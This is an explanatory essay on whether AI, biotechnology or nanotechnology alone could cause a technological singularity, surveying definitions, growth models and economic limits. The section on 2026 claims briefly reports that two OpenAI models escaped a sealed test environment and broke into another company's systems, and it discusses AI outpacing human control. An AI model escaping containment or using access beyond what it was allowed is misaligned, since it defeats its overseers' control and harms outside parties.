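# Can a technological singularity come from AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology alone?

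## What is a singularity, and does it require greater intelligence?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress accelerates beyond human understanding or control. The idea depends on feedback. If a technology helps to improve itself, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. In the best-known version, the technology is artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do tasks people need thought to do. Some writers focus instead on biotechnology, the engineering of living things, which might produce more intelligent people, or on nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, which might produce factories that copy themselves. Writers disagree about whether any one of the three could start and complete a singularity by itself or whether several would have to advance together. Some of this dispute is about the technologies themselves,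 but a good deal of it arises because people use the words "singularity" and "alone" in different ways.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

In a 1958 tribute to the computer pioneer John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Humanity appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. This is the earliest known use of the word for technology. It describes accelerating progress and a break with the past, but does not mention superhuman minds or any particular technology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the passage and remarks that von Neumann still seems to have had normal progress in mind.

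I. J. Good, a British statistician, brought in the superhuman minds in 1965. His argument, which Vinge also quotes, runs as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
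5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first three steps are hard to fault because they follow largely from the definition. The fourth could fail, because a machine may well design a better one and then find the next improvement harder than the last, so that progress slows instead of exploding. The next section gives formulas for how the outcome depends on the returns to research. Good also goes from designing a machine to having one without saying who would build it or from what materials. This omission matters a great deal to whether AI alone could produce a singularity. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. None did, but that is little reason to doubt his logic.

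Vinge wrote his essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He joined von Neumann's break in history to Good's explosion and predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He would be surprised, he added, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways for it to come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
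- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect.

The machines, the networks and the interfaces all depend in large part on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his thirty-year estimate on the hardware trend. He gives no such timetable for the biological route and says little more about it in the essay. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) again included biology, as one possible source of intelligence amplification (raising human intellect with drugs, genes, implants, networks or computer tools, rather than building separate machine minds). Neither list includes nanotechnology. In 1993 he does credit Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed molecular machines that put atoms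 in chosen positions, with showing how far technical improvement may go. But he expects that kind of improvement to occur around a singularity and does not treat it as the cause.

In the 2005 talk, Vinge also corrected the common belief that something must become infinite at a singularity. In mathematics, he said, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. He distinguished a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years and people might argue afterwards about when it began, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's biotechnology story *Blood Music*.

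### Why Vinge insists on greater intelligence

Vinge considers superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he writes, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He takes this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, who argued in 1969 that progress was heading for a golden age and would then stop.

Later in the essay, Vinge describes a future without a singularity. Hardware performance would start to level off around the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. They would have very powerful hardware but be unable to improve it further, and nothing would ever "wake up." People living then would probably see it as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge notes that Stent said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his own forecast of such a future.

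Vinge argues that the supply of minds able to design and absorb new things limits progress, however fast the other steps become, and that more wealth would not remove this limit. He compares this to evolution. Animals adapt to a problem about as fast as natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thinks minds that could run these trials faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

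Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. But he also counts every improvement in people's access to information as an increase, in some sense, over natural intelligence, and guesses that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. This blurs his line between superhuman intellect and ordinary technical progress, because if a workstation amplifies intelligence, so does much of that progress.

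Many people use the word more loosely, for any technical change big enough to remake society. Molecular manufacturing is a standard example, since machines that build goods atom by atom might make most material things cheap even if nobody became cleverer. Vinge would call that a glut of riches rather than a singularity. The looser use is at least as old as his, because von Neumann's remark fits it, and Vinge acknowledges with "for me" that he is choosing a definition.

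### Three schools and nine meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, tried to clear up the confusion in a short essay (Yudkowsky, 2007). He identifies three schools of thought about the singularity and attributes to each a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that people underestimate future technological change. They expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, but each advance speeds up later ones. The strong version of the claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

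Vinge's event-horizon school holds that technology will soon improve on human brains, which have produced all progress so far, and that this will make the future different in kind from anything better gadgets could bring. In its strong form, the school holds that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as Deep Blue.

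The intelligence-explosion school of Good and Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that produces greater intelligence "closes the loop". Yudkowsky's example is brain-computer interfaces, not AI. People who had them would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. In the strong version of the claim, the process is like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. On this view, the process produces superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best humans, before physical limits stop it.

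Yudkowsky says that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That prediction contradicts the event-horizon school, which holds that the future past that point is unpredictable. It also assumes that the new minds would not change the rate of growth.

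In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings of "singularity" that he found in the literature. He does not sort them by whether they require greater intelligence, but his wording makes this clear for most of them.

| Meaning | What happens | Is greater intelligence part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|
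| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human minds | Yes |
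| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | No; rapid change alone can do it |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | No, though succession by AI is one form |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays more and more but ends in a crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | No |
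| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | No |

Only two of the nine meanings include greater intelligence by definition. People argue most about these two, along with accelerating change and the prediction horizon. According to Sandberg, hardly anyone defends infinite progress. He regrets that the word "singularity" has led some readers to assume that everyone means infinite progress and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

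Sandberg also describes the reverse case, in which superhuman minds arrive without any acceleration. If machine intelligence rose at a constant rate from far below the human level, people would notice little for a long time, because they are poor at telling sub-human levels apart. When the machines then crossed the narrow range of human ability, the steady rise would look like a sudden leap. This would be a momentous event even though progress had not accelerated. Greater intelligence and accelerating progress are therefore separate, and a theory that connects them has to explain the link.

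Part of the link may not need *greater* intelligence. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) reviews the mathematical models of growth and concludes that they strongly support the expectation that extremely rapid growth is likely if mental capital, whether in people or in machines, becomes fairly cheap to copy. A million copies of a competent engineer would meet that condition, and none of them would need to be cleverer than the original. This is a weakness in Vinge's position if it is read as a claim about causes, because a large enough increase in the *quantity* of ordinary intelligence might also ease the bottleneck he describes.

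Whether nanotechnology alone can bring about a singularity depends on the definition, as an invented case shows. Suppose nanotechnology produces a desktop factory that can make most goods and can also copy itself in a month. One factory becomes 4,096 in a year, and within a few years everybody has several. Human minds stay the same, and human engineers still design the products. A person who defines a singularity as accelerating change, with its upheaval in the economy, may say that one has just happened. A person who defines it as self-improving technology should hesitate, because the factories have multiplied without getting better. If engineers use them to build improved factories, and use those to build better ones still, the answer becomes yes. Someone who means an intelligence explosion will say no in either case, and Vinge would say that his glut of riches has arrived.

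### What "alone" can mean

The word "alone" is also ambiguous, with at least three senses. A technology might *start* the process alone, though other technologies may contribute later. It might have a *closed loop*, meaning it keeps improving itself without a matching advance in any other technology. Or its effects might stay *contained* within its own field.

People who believe that a single technology is enough nearly always mean that it could start the process, and some also mean that it could close the loop. Good's machine starts the explosion and sustains it by designing its successors. Yudkowsky explicitly speaks of closing the loop. Vinge claims less. He thinks any of his four routes could get there first, but he expects work on AI and work on intelligence amplification to help each other, and three of the routes rely on the chip industry. None of these writers thinks the effects would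 stay within one field. Medicine and manufacturing, for example, would almost certainly change too.

By contrast, people who say that a singularity takes many technologies often have its end result in mind. For example, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) says that Kurzweil expects people to transcend their bodies and brains and merge with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. That description includes several technologies from the outset (a later section covers his three overlapping revolutions), but AI could still have started it all. Pointing out that an AI singularity would spread to biology and materials science refutes only the claim that it would stay confined to AI, which nobody makes.

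On the more serious version of the many-technologies view, AI cannot improve itself in a closed loop. It needs chips, chips need factories, and factories need power and machine tools, so AI can progress only as fast as these allow. Even Yudkowsky's essay lends this objection some support, because it credits nanotechnology as well as smarter-than-human minds with moving progress onto the timescale of transistors. AI would still have started the singularity alone if those minds invented the nanotechnology with the tools they already had, but not if the nanotechnology had to come from somewhere else.

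Whether a technology could cause a singularity alone depends partly on where its boundaries are drawn. If AI means only software, a loop that needs better chips is open, but if AI also includes the chips, power stations and mines, almost any loop is closed and the claim means very little. A fairer test is to hold the other technologies at their present level and rate of improvement, and ask whether the loop still runs away. A technology that passes would count as causing a singularity alone, even if it later transformed the others.

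### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several prominent people announced that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk said so in January, according to Kahn. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Journalists interpreted his claim differently. Fortune (2026) explained the singularity as the emergence of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) explained it as technology that can improve itself. These claims would need different evidence, and Altman's remark alone does not show which one he meant. He spoke days after OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) recounts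 that episode and rejects his claim.

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, used the term for something more measurable. In August they told their investors that the world had entered the singularity as of January 1st, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". According to figures the company gave Kahn, incorporations through its service for founding companies had more than doubled, new sign-ups were up 50 per cent on the year, and the median new business was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. This is a fairly mild form of accelerating change. A very good year for new firms could be the start of runaway growth, but it could also reflect a single large improvement in the tools that small firms use, after which growth settles down again.

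Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest definition. In *Import AI 480*, an issue of his newsletter, he says that we are in the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as the period when science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of them. This is close to Sandberg's prediction horizon, and it requires no mind greater than a human one. According to Kahn, Clark has quoted Vinge for a similar definition, in which AI speeds up science to a pace that humans struggle to match. That definition includes the rapid progress Vinge described but omits greater-than-human intelligence, which he called the essence of the singularity.

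There is some evidence of a singularity by Clark's definition, at least in mathematics. His example is a conjecture about quantum computing, open since 2008. The start-up Physical Superintelligence ran an AI system on it, and on the third day the system had a complete proof that proof-checking software accepted. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems, and Kahn writes that people may need months or years to understand them. In this case, AI is producing results faster than people can understand them. But a backlog of unread proofs in one subject falls well short of runaway progress across technology. Clark, like Altman and Musk, also has a stake in a company that builds AI.

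In a lecture at the October meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok, Clark announced, "The singularity is here." Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, explains the word there as AI development outpacing human control, which is yet another meaning of the term. The lecture also included an extreme scenario in which the US economy grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is roughly 9 per cent a year, which is very fast for a rich country but still well within what economists can describe. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious than the others and placed humanity only "in the foothills of the singularity".

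According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Clark told the bankers that better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure makes more capable AI possible. AI starts this loop but does not complete it alone, because the loop also depends on advances in other fields. In May, Clark had considered a tighter loop, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor with no human involved. He put the chance of that at 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). His forecast therefore implied that people were probably still needed to build the next AI system when he declared in October that the singularity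 had begun.

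## When can a technology accelerate its own progress?

Engineers use computers to design better computers and machine tools to make better machine tools. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that arguably most technologies have a feedback loop of this kind. Most technologies have not had runaway progress, so a loop alone is not enough to cause it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that positive feedback in AI does not imply runaway growth, because hardware, energy, data, human decisions and diminishing returns may all limit it. Runaway progress depends mainly on whether a technology gets better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find.

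### The condition for a runaway

Let $S$ be a technology's performance, measured by how much research it can do in a month. Let $I$ be the total research effort that has gone into the technology so far. Suppose that, in suitable units, performance grows as a power of total effort:

$$S = I^r$$

The exponent $r$, called the returns to research, is the number of times performance doubles when total effort doubles. If $r$ is 2, doubling total effort quadruples performance. If $r$ is 0.5, performance doubles only when total effort quadruples.

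Now suppose the technology does all the research itself. Total effort then grows in proportion to performance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto S = I^r$$

The time between doublings follows in four steps:

1. To double $S$, total effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$.
2. Once that has happened, the next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the last one did.
3. But the technology now does research twice as fast.
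4. So the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}/2$, or $2^{(1-r)/r}$, times as long as the last.

If $r$ is above 1, this factor is less than 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, the technology keeps improving but each doubling takes longer. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) state the condition in words: progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output, because the next doubling can then draw on more than twice as much input.

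Small differences in $r$ matter a great deal. In this table, the first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.89 times | the same | 1.19 times |
| Tenth doubling | 4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 6.3 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 8.3 years | 20 years | 164 years |

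When $r$ is 1.2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a little over nine years. When $r$ is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and the first fifteen take about 66 years.

Performance would not really become infinite in the tenth year. Sandberg discusses a standard equation for the growth of knowledge, in which the rate of growth is proportional to existing knowledge raised to a power. Total effort in the formula above grows in the same way, with $r$ as the power. Some economists exclude powers above 1 because they lead to infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, since a model can describe growth well until something it leaves out becomes important. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists take them as a sign that the theory has reached its limits.

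World population growth may be a historical example. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people have more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. This loop makes the modelled population reach infinity on a definite date. Several researchers found that the historical figures fitted such a curve well, but Sandberg notes that population has departed from it since 1970. If they were right about the earlier figures, the loop accelerated growth for a long time and then stopped accelerating it, without reaching a singularity.

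### Cycle time

In the formula, doubling times can shrink without limit, but in practice each round of improvement has a cycle time, the least time people or machines need to make an improvement and use it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading AI system takes about three months, producing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. If a round of improvement means raising a generation of cleverer children who become scientists, it takes about 25 years. Twenty rounds take 5 years at three months each and 500 years at 25 years each.

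Cycle time can turn an accelerating process into an exponential one. In the example with $r = 1.2$, the thirteenth doubling takes three months and later ones would take less. But if each round takes at least three months and yields at most one doubling, performance doubles every three months from then on. With a 25-year cycle, the limit applies from the start.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses as an illustration the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, the number would have doubled every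 tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy. It would be a poor one for acceleration, because the number of neutrons in a pile with a constant multiplication factor grows exponentially, and its doubling time never shortens.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay in a mathematical model. In the model, the strength of the feedback determines whether gains amplify, and the length of the development cycle limits how fast they do so. More money and researchers can speed up progress, but beyond some point they cannot speed up the amplification unless the cycle also gets shorter. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten some of its own development cycles, whereas people could probably do much less to shorten the time a child takes to grow up.

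A slow feedback loop could in principle still produce runaway progress if each round brought a large enough gain. But over several centuries, another technology would have many chances to do so first.

### The ceiling

A feedback loop also needs room for improvement. It stops yielding gains when it reaches its ceiling, which is a physical or biological limit. Sandberg describes the simplest case, a logistic curve, in which knowledge grows exponentially at first and then levels off as it approaches the total that anyone can know.

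Ceilings vary enormously. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency. Engineers can at most double that efficiency, and a ceiling this near prevents a runaway whatever the value of $r$. Davidson and colleagues estimate, with wide uncertainty, that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient (roughly forty doublings) before it approached physical limits. With $r$ at 1.2 and no minimum cycle time, the software would reach that ceiling about a month before the date on which the formula gives infinity, so the ceiling would hardly affect most of the runaway.

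By the same estimate, a trillionfold gain in efficiency would equal about four jumps in ability as large as the one between OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The gain may be less dramatic than it sounds, because its importance depends on how much more the technology could do at its ceiling.

In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a technology nears the limit of its current approach, which eventually ends the amplification. A scientific breakthrough can then raise the limit and restart the amplification. A technology might therefore go through several short runaways with pauses between them. The pauses could be long if people had to wait for a discovery in another field.

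### Copying and improving

A population of replicators, machines or organisms that copy themselves, can grow very fast without the replicators improving. According to Davidson and colleagues, fruit flies can grow from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. With unlimited food, two flies could become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. But the growth rate does not rise, because the flies do not get better at breeding.

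The number of desktop factories in the previous section's example likewise doubles every month. Now suppose that each generation takes 10 per cent less time to copy itself than the one before. The copying times are then 1 month, 0.9 months, 0.81 months and so on, and they never add up to more than 10 months, however many generations there are. Either case might produce a capability explosion, very fast growth in what a civilisation can make, but growth accelerates only when each generation of factories improves on the last.

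Copying is the borderline case where $r$ is 1, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Davidson and colleagues argue that if the robots also improve robot technology at all, doubling their number more than doubles output, and growth accelerates. They set aside resource shortages at first, then argue that innovation has more than made up for past scarcities of raw materials. Their argument applies to robots that can build everything robots need. Most machines loosely called self-copying would fall well short of that.

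Copying matters most when the copies do research. In a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Sandberg reviews, people spend money on machines about as capable as human computer scientists. The larger research community makes computing get cheaper faster, so the same money buys more machine researchers. At one rate of spending, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. If people spend a hundredth as much, it takes about 21 years. These times should not be taken seriously, though, because the model has no ceiling and no minimum cycle time.

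### Faster minds and better minds

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing power grows very rapidly.

Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for a speed explosion in 1996 and has since stopped endorsing it. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. When machines as able as humans do the research, they double their own speed after two years. They then do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so the whole series ends after four years. This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, which is more favorable to an explosion than any fixed value of $r$ in the formula above.

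Hutter points out that progress could accelerate without anyone becoming more intelligent. He imagines a society of minds running as software in a simulated world. If engineers use extra computing power to speed up the minds and their world together, the inhabitants notice no change except that the outside world appears to slow down. Outsiders see them speed up until nobody can follow what they do. If the engineers instead use the extra power to add inhabitants, each individual is no cleverer than before. The society might make more inventions per year, and perhaps it would count as cleverer as a whole, as an ant colony does. But Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make more intelligent decisions.

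The distinction is not completely sharp. If a mind speeds up while the world around it does not, it has more time to think about each decision and will often decide better. But it can also run short of new information, because experiments and other people still move at their old pace.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, no amount of extra computing power can beat a player with a perfect strategy, so a speed explosion there would not produce an intelligence explosion. A mathematical measure of general intelligence that he helped to develop also has a maximum. He doubts that humans are near the upper limit but cannot rule it out. He thinks physical and biological limits probably prevent a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering, but he gives no detailed argument for this.

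### Methods that can be extended

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that people need an "extendible method" to get from a machine of human-level intelligence to a more intelligent one. A method of making minds is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent minds.

People can already make human-level minds reliably by having children. But, as David Chalmers points out, better sex does not turn babies into geniuses. Brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain, has a similar problem. Once the simulation is accurate, making it more accurate yields only a more faithful copy of the same mind. But if people produced a human-level mind by writing a program, by machine learning or by artificial evolution, they could probably get a better mind by improving the program, the learning method or the selection process.

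These judgements can change. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering may make reproduction extendible. Emulated brains could also run on faster hardware, or researchers could modify them and use them to find an extendible method. So reaching human-level intelligence does not necessarily mean that a runaway is close.

Extendibility does not guarantee large gains either. Chalmers's version of Good's argument also relies on a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every generation is more intelligent than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

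Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still finds it plausible that increases in intelligence bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing comparable. The comparison is good evidence that modest differences in ability can have large effects, but much weaker evidence that the effects stay large generation after generation, as a runaway requires.

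He also points out that a self-amplifying ability need not be general intelligence. Programs might become much better at writing programs without becoming equally good at science or at making peace. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which affect the whole economy. Runaway growth in the narrow abilities would be a singularity only if it also improved enough of the broad ones.

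### Can anyone measure the returns?

Yudkowsky calls the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He describes three possible outcomes:

- In a fizzle, the easy discoveries run out. Each further gain in performance takes many times more computing power, so even millions of copies of von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
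- In a combustion, AI raises economic growth gradually. The economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and its growth has been roughly exponential for decades.
- In an explosion, an AI improves its own software or obtains more hardware, and soon far exceeds its makers.

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than not. He argues that evolution did not need exponentially more selection to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than it had needed for earlier steps. He also argues that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in its own hardware and software, while humans have never been able to use theirs to make their brains larger or faster. He admits that his account of evolution is greatly oversimplified. Natural selection and engineering also work differently, so what was easy for one may be hard for the other. He presents the size of the returns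 from such reinvestment as an open problem, and it is still unsolved.

Cunningham and colleagues show that if progress is steady, dividing the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of research effort gives $r$. If performance doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, $r$ is 2. These growth rates are hard to obtain because research effort includes people, experiments and computer time, and AI companies publish little about how they divide their spending among these.

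The choice of measure also matters. If $S$ is research output, as in the formula above, doubling performance doubles research. But researchers usually measure something else, such as software efficiency, and doubling that may not double research output. If $r$ is 1.2 but each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only 0.8 of a doubling, the product is 0.96 and progress slows down. Hutter shows that the scale can also mislead. A chess program whose score rises from 0 towards a maximum of 1 does not explode, but rescaling the same scores can make them go to infinity.

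For AI software, Davidson and colleagues quote a central estimate of 1.2 for $r$ and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 34 months when $r$ is 0.4 and about 7 months when $r$ is 3.6.

The most damaging objection is that $r$ is unlikely to stay constant. It may fall as researchers use up the easy ideas or approach a ceiling, and rise when they find a new approach. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stops accelerating. The formula is still useful for judging whether a loop is accelerating now, but it is a poor guide to what will happen twenty doublings later.

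Rapid progress does not show that $r$ is above 1 either. In Burtsev's model, a large human research effort can produce fast progress without amplification, and a loop that has just begun to amplify can look ordinary. Weak feedback can still matter. In one of his scenarios, which uses invented values, the loop never crosses the threshold but shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74.

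### Four questions for each technology

So far the technology has done all its own research and needed nothing from other fields. If it needs better factories or scientific instruments, slow progress in those may hold it back, as the next section explains. Several loops may also succeed together where each would fail separately. Burtsev shows this for AI laboratories that learn from one another, and the same could be true of technologies. To find out whether AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology could run away alone, four questions need answers:

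- Returns: does doubling the total research effort more than double the technology's ability to do further research, and for how long?
- Cycle time: how soon can people or machines put one round of improvement to work on the next?
- Ceiling: how much better can the technology become, and would that be enough for a singularity?
- Closed loop: can it keep improving if other technologies advance only at their present rate?

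## Do slow fields hold back a fast one?

Most technologies need things from outside their own field to improve. A laboratory with a brilliant AI system still needs instruments, materials, electricity and time to run experiments. If these inputs cannot replace one another, the one that improves most slowly eventually limits overall progress, and improving the others further hardly helps. This is the best argument that a singularity has to involve many technologies speeding up together. Economists have developed the argument in the most detail, and they often call the slow inputs "weak links".

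Suppose a round of research takes 100 days, with 90 for design and analysis and 10 for an experiment that nobody can speed up. If AI makes the design and analysis ten times as fast, the round takes 19 days, so research goes about 5.3 times as fast. If AI makes them a hundred times as fast, the round takes 10.9 days, and research goes about 9.2 times as fast. Even if they took no time at all, the experiment would still take 10 days, so research can go at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Later improvements in AI add little because, after the first one, the experiment takes up more than half of the round.

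### How easily one input can replace another

The example assumes that every round needs the full experiment, but researchers might need less experimentation if they did more analysis. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. A low σ means that the inputs are poor replacements for each other.

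For two equally weighted inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, a standard formula for output is:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X_1^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/X_1 + 1/X_2}$$

If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Raising $X_1$ alone to 10 increases output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 increases output to 1.98. Even an unlimited amount of $X_1$ would only double output, to 2.

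The table gives output for other elasticities when the second input stays at 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | First input × 10 | First input × 100 | First input × 1 million | First input unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 | no limit |

The limit disappears once σ reaches 1. When σ is 2, output grows almost in proportion to the fast input, because enough of it can substitute for the slow input. When σ is just below 1, there is still a limit, such as 512 at σ = 0.9, but it may be too high to matter much.

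The weights matter too. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of AI and software, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) give the general formula for the limit when σ is below 1:

$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here θ is the weight of the fast input. If θ is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the limit is 10. The 100-day research round is an example of this case, because adding the times of its two steps gives the same formula.

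A limit of this kind stops the runaway described in the previous section, even if the returns to research, r, are above 1. If a technology's research needs a fixed outside input and σ is below 1, the technology can do only so much research in a year, however good it becomes. The total research done so far then grows by at most a constant amount each year, so each doubling of performance eventually takes $2^{1/r}$ times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, that is 1.78 times as long, compared with 0.89 times when the technology needed nothing from outside. If the outside input improves by 3 per cent a year, performance eventually grows at a constant rate of about 3.6 per cent a year.

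### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described a version of this for whole economies in 1967. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages. Schools and hospitals then have to raise wages to keep their staff, even if teachers and nurses are no more productive than before. Their services become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Since people cannot replace schooling with manufactured goods, they spend a growing share of their income on the slow sectors. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The fast sectors shrink as a share of the economy because their productivity has risen so much, so further progress in them adds less to overall growth.

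Computers seem to show the same pattern. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Prices fell faster than use grew, which is consistent with an elasticity below 1. Falling prices push the share down, but giving computers new tasks pushes it up, as the earlier rise shows.

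Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for the tasks that make up production. They cite estimates of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital (machines, buildings and software) and labour, and argue that the figure for tasks should be lower. These estimates are good evidence that machines and people have been poor substitutes for each other, but weaker evidence about the future, because they come from a time when machines could do little of the thinking.

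### When economists' models produce a singularity

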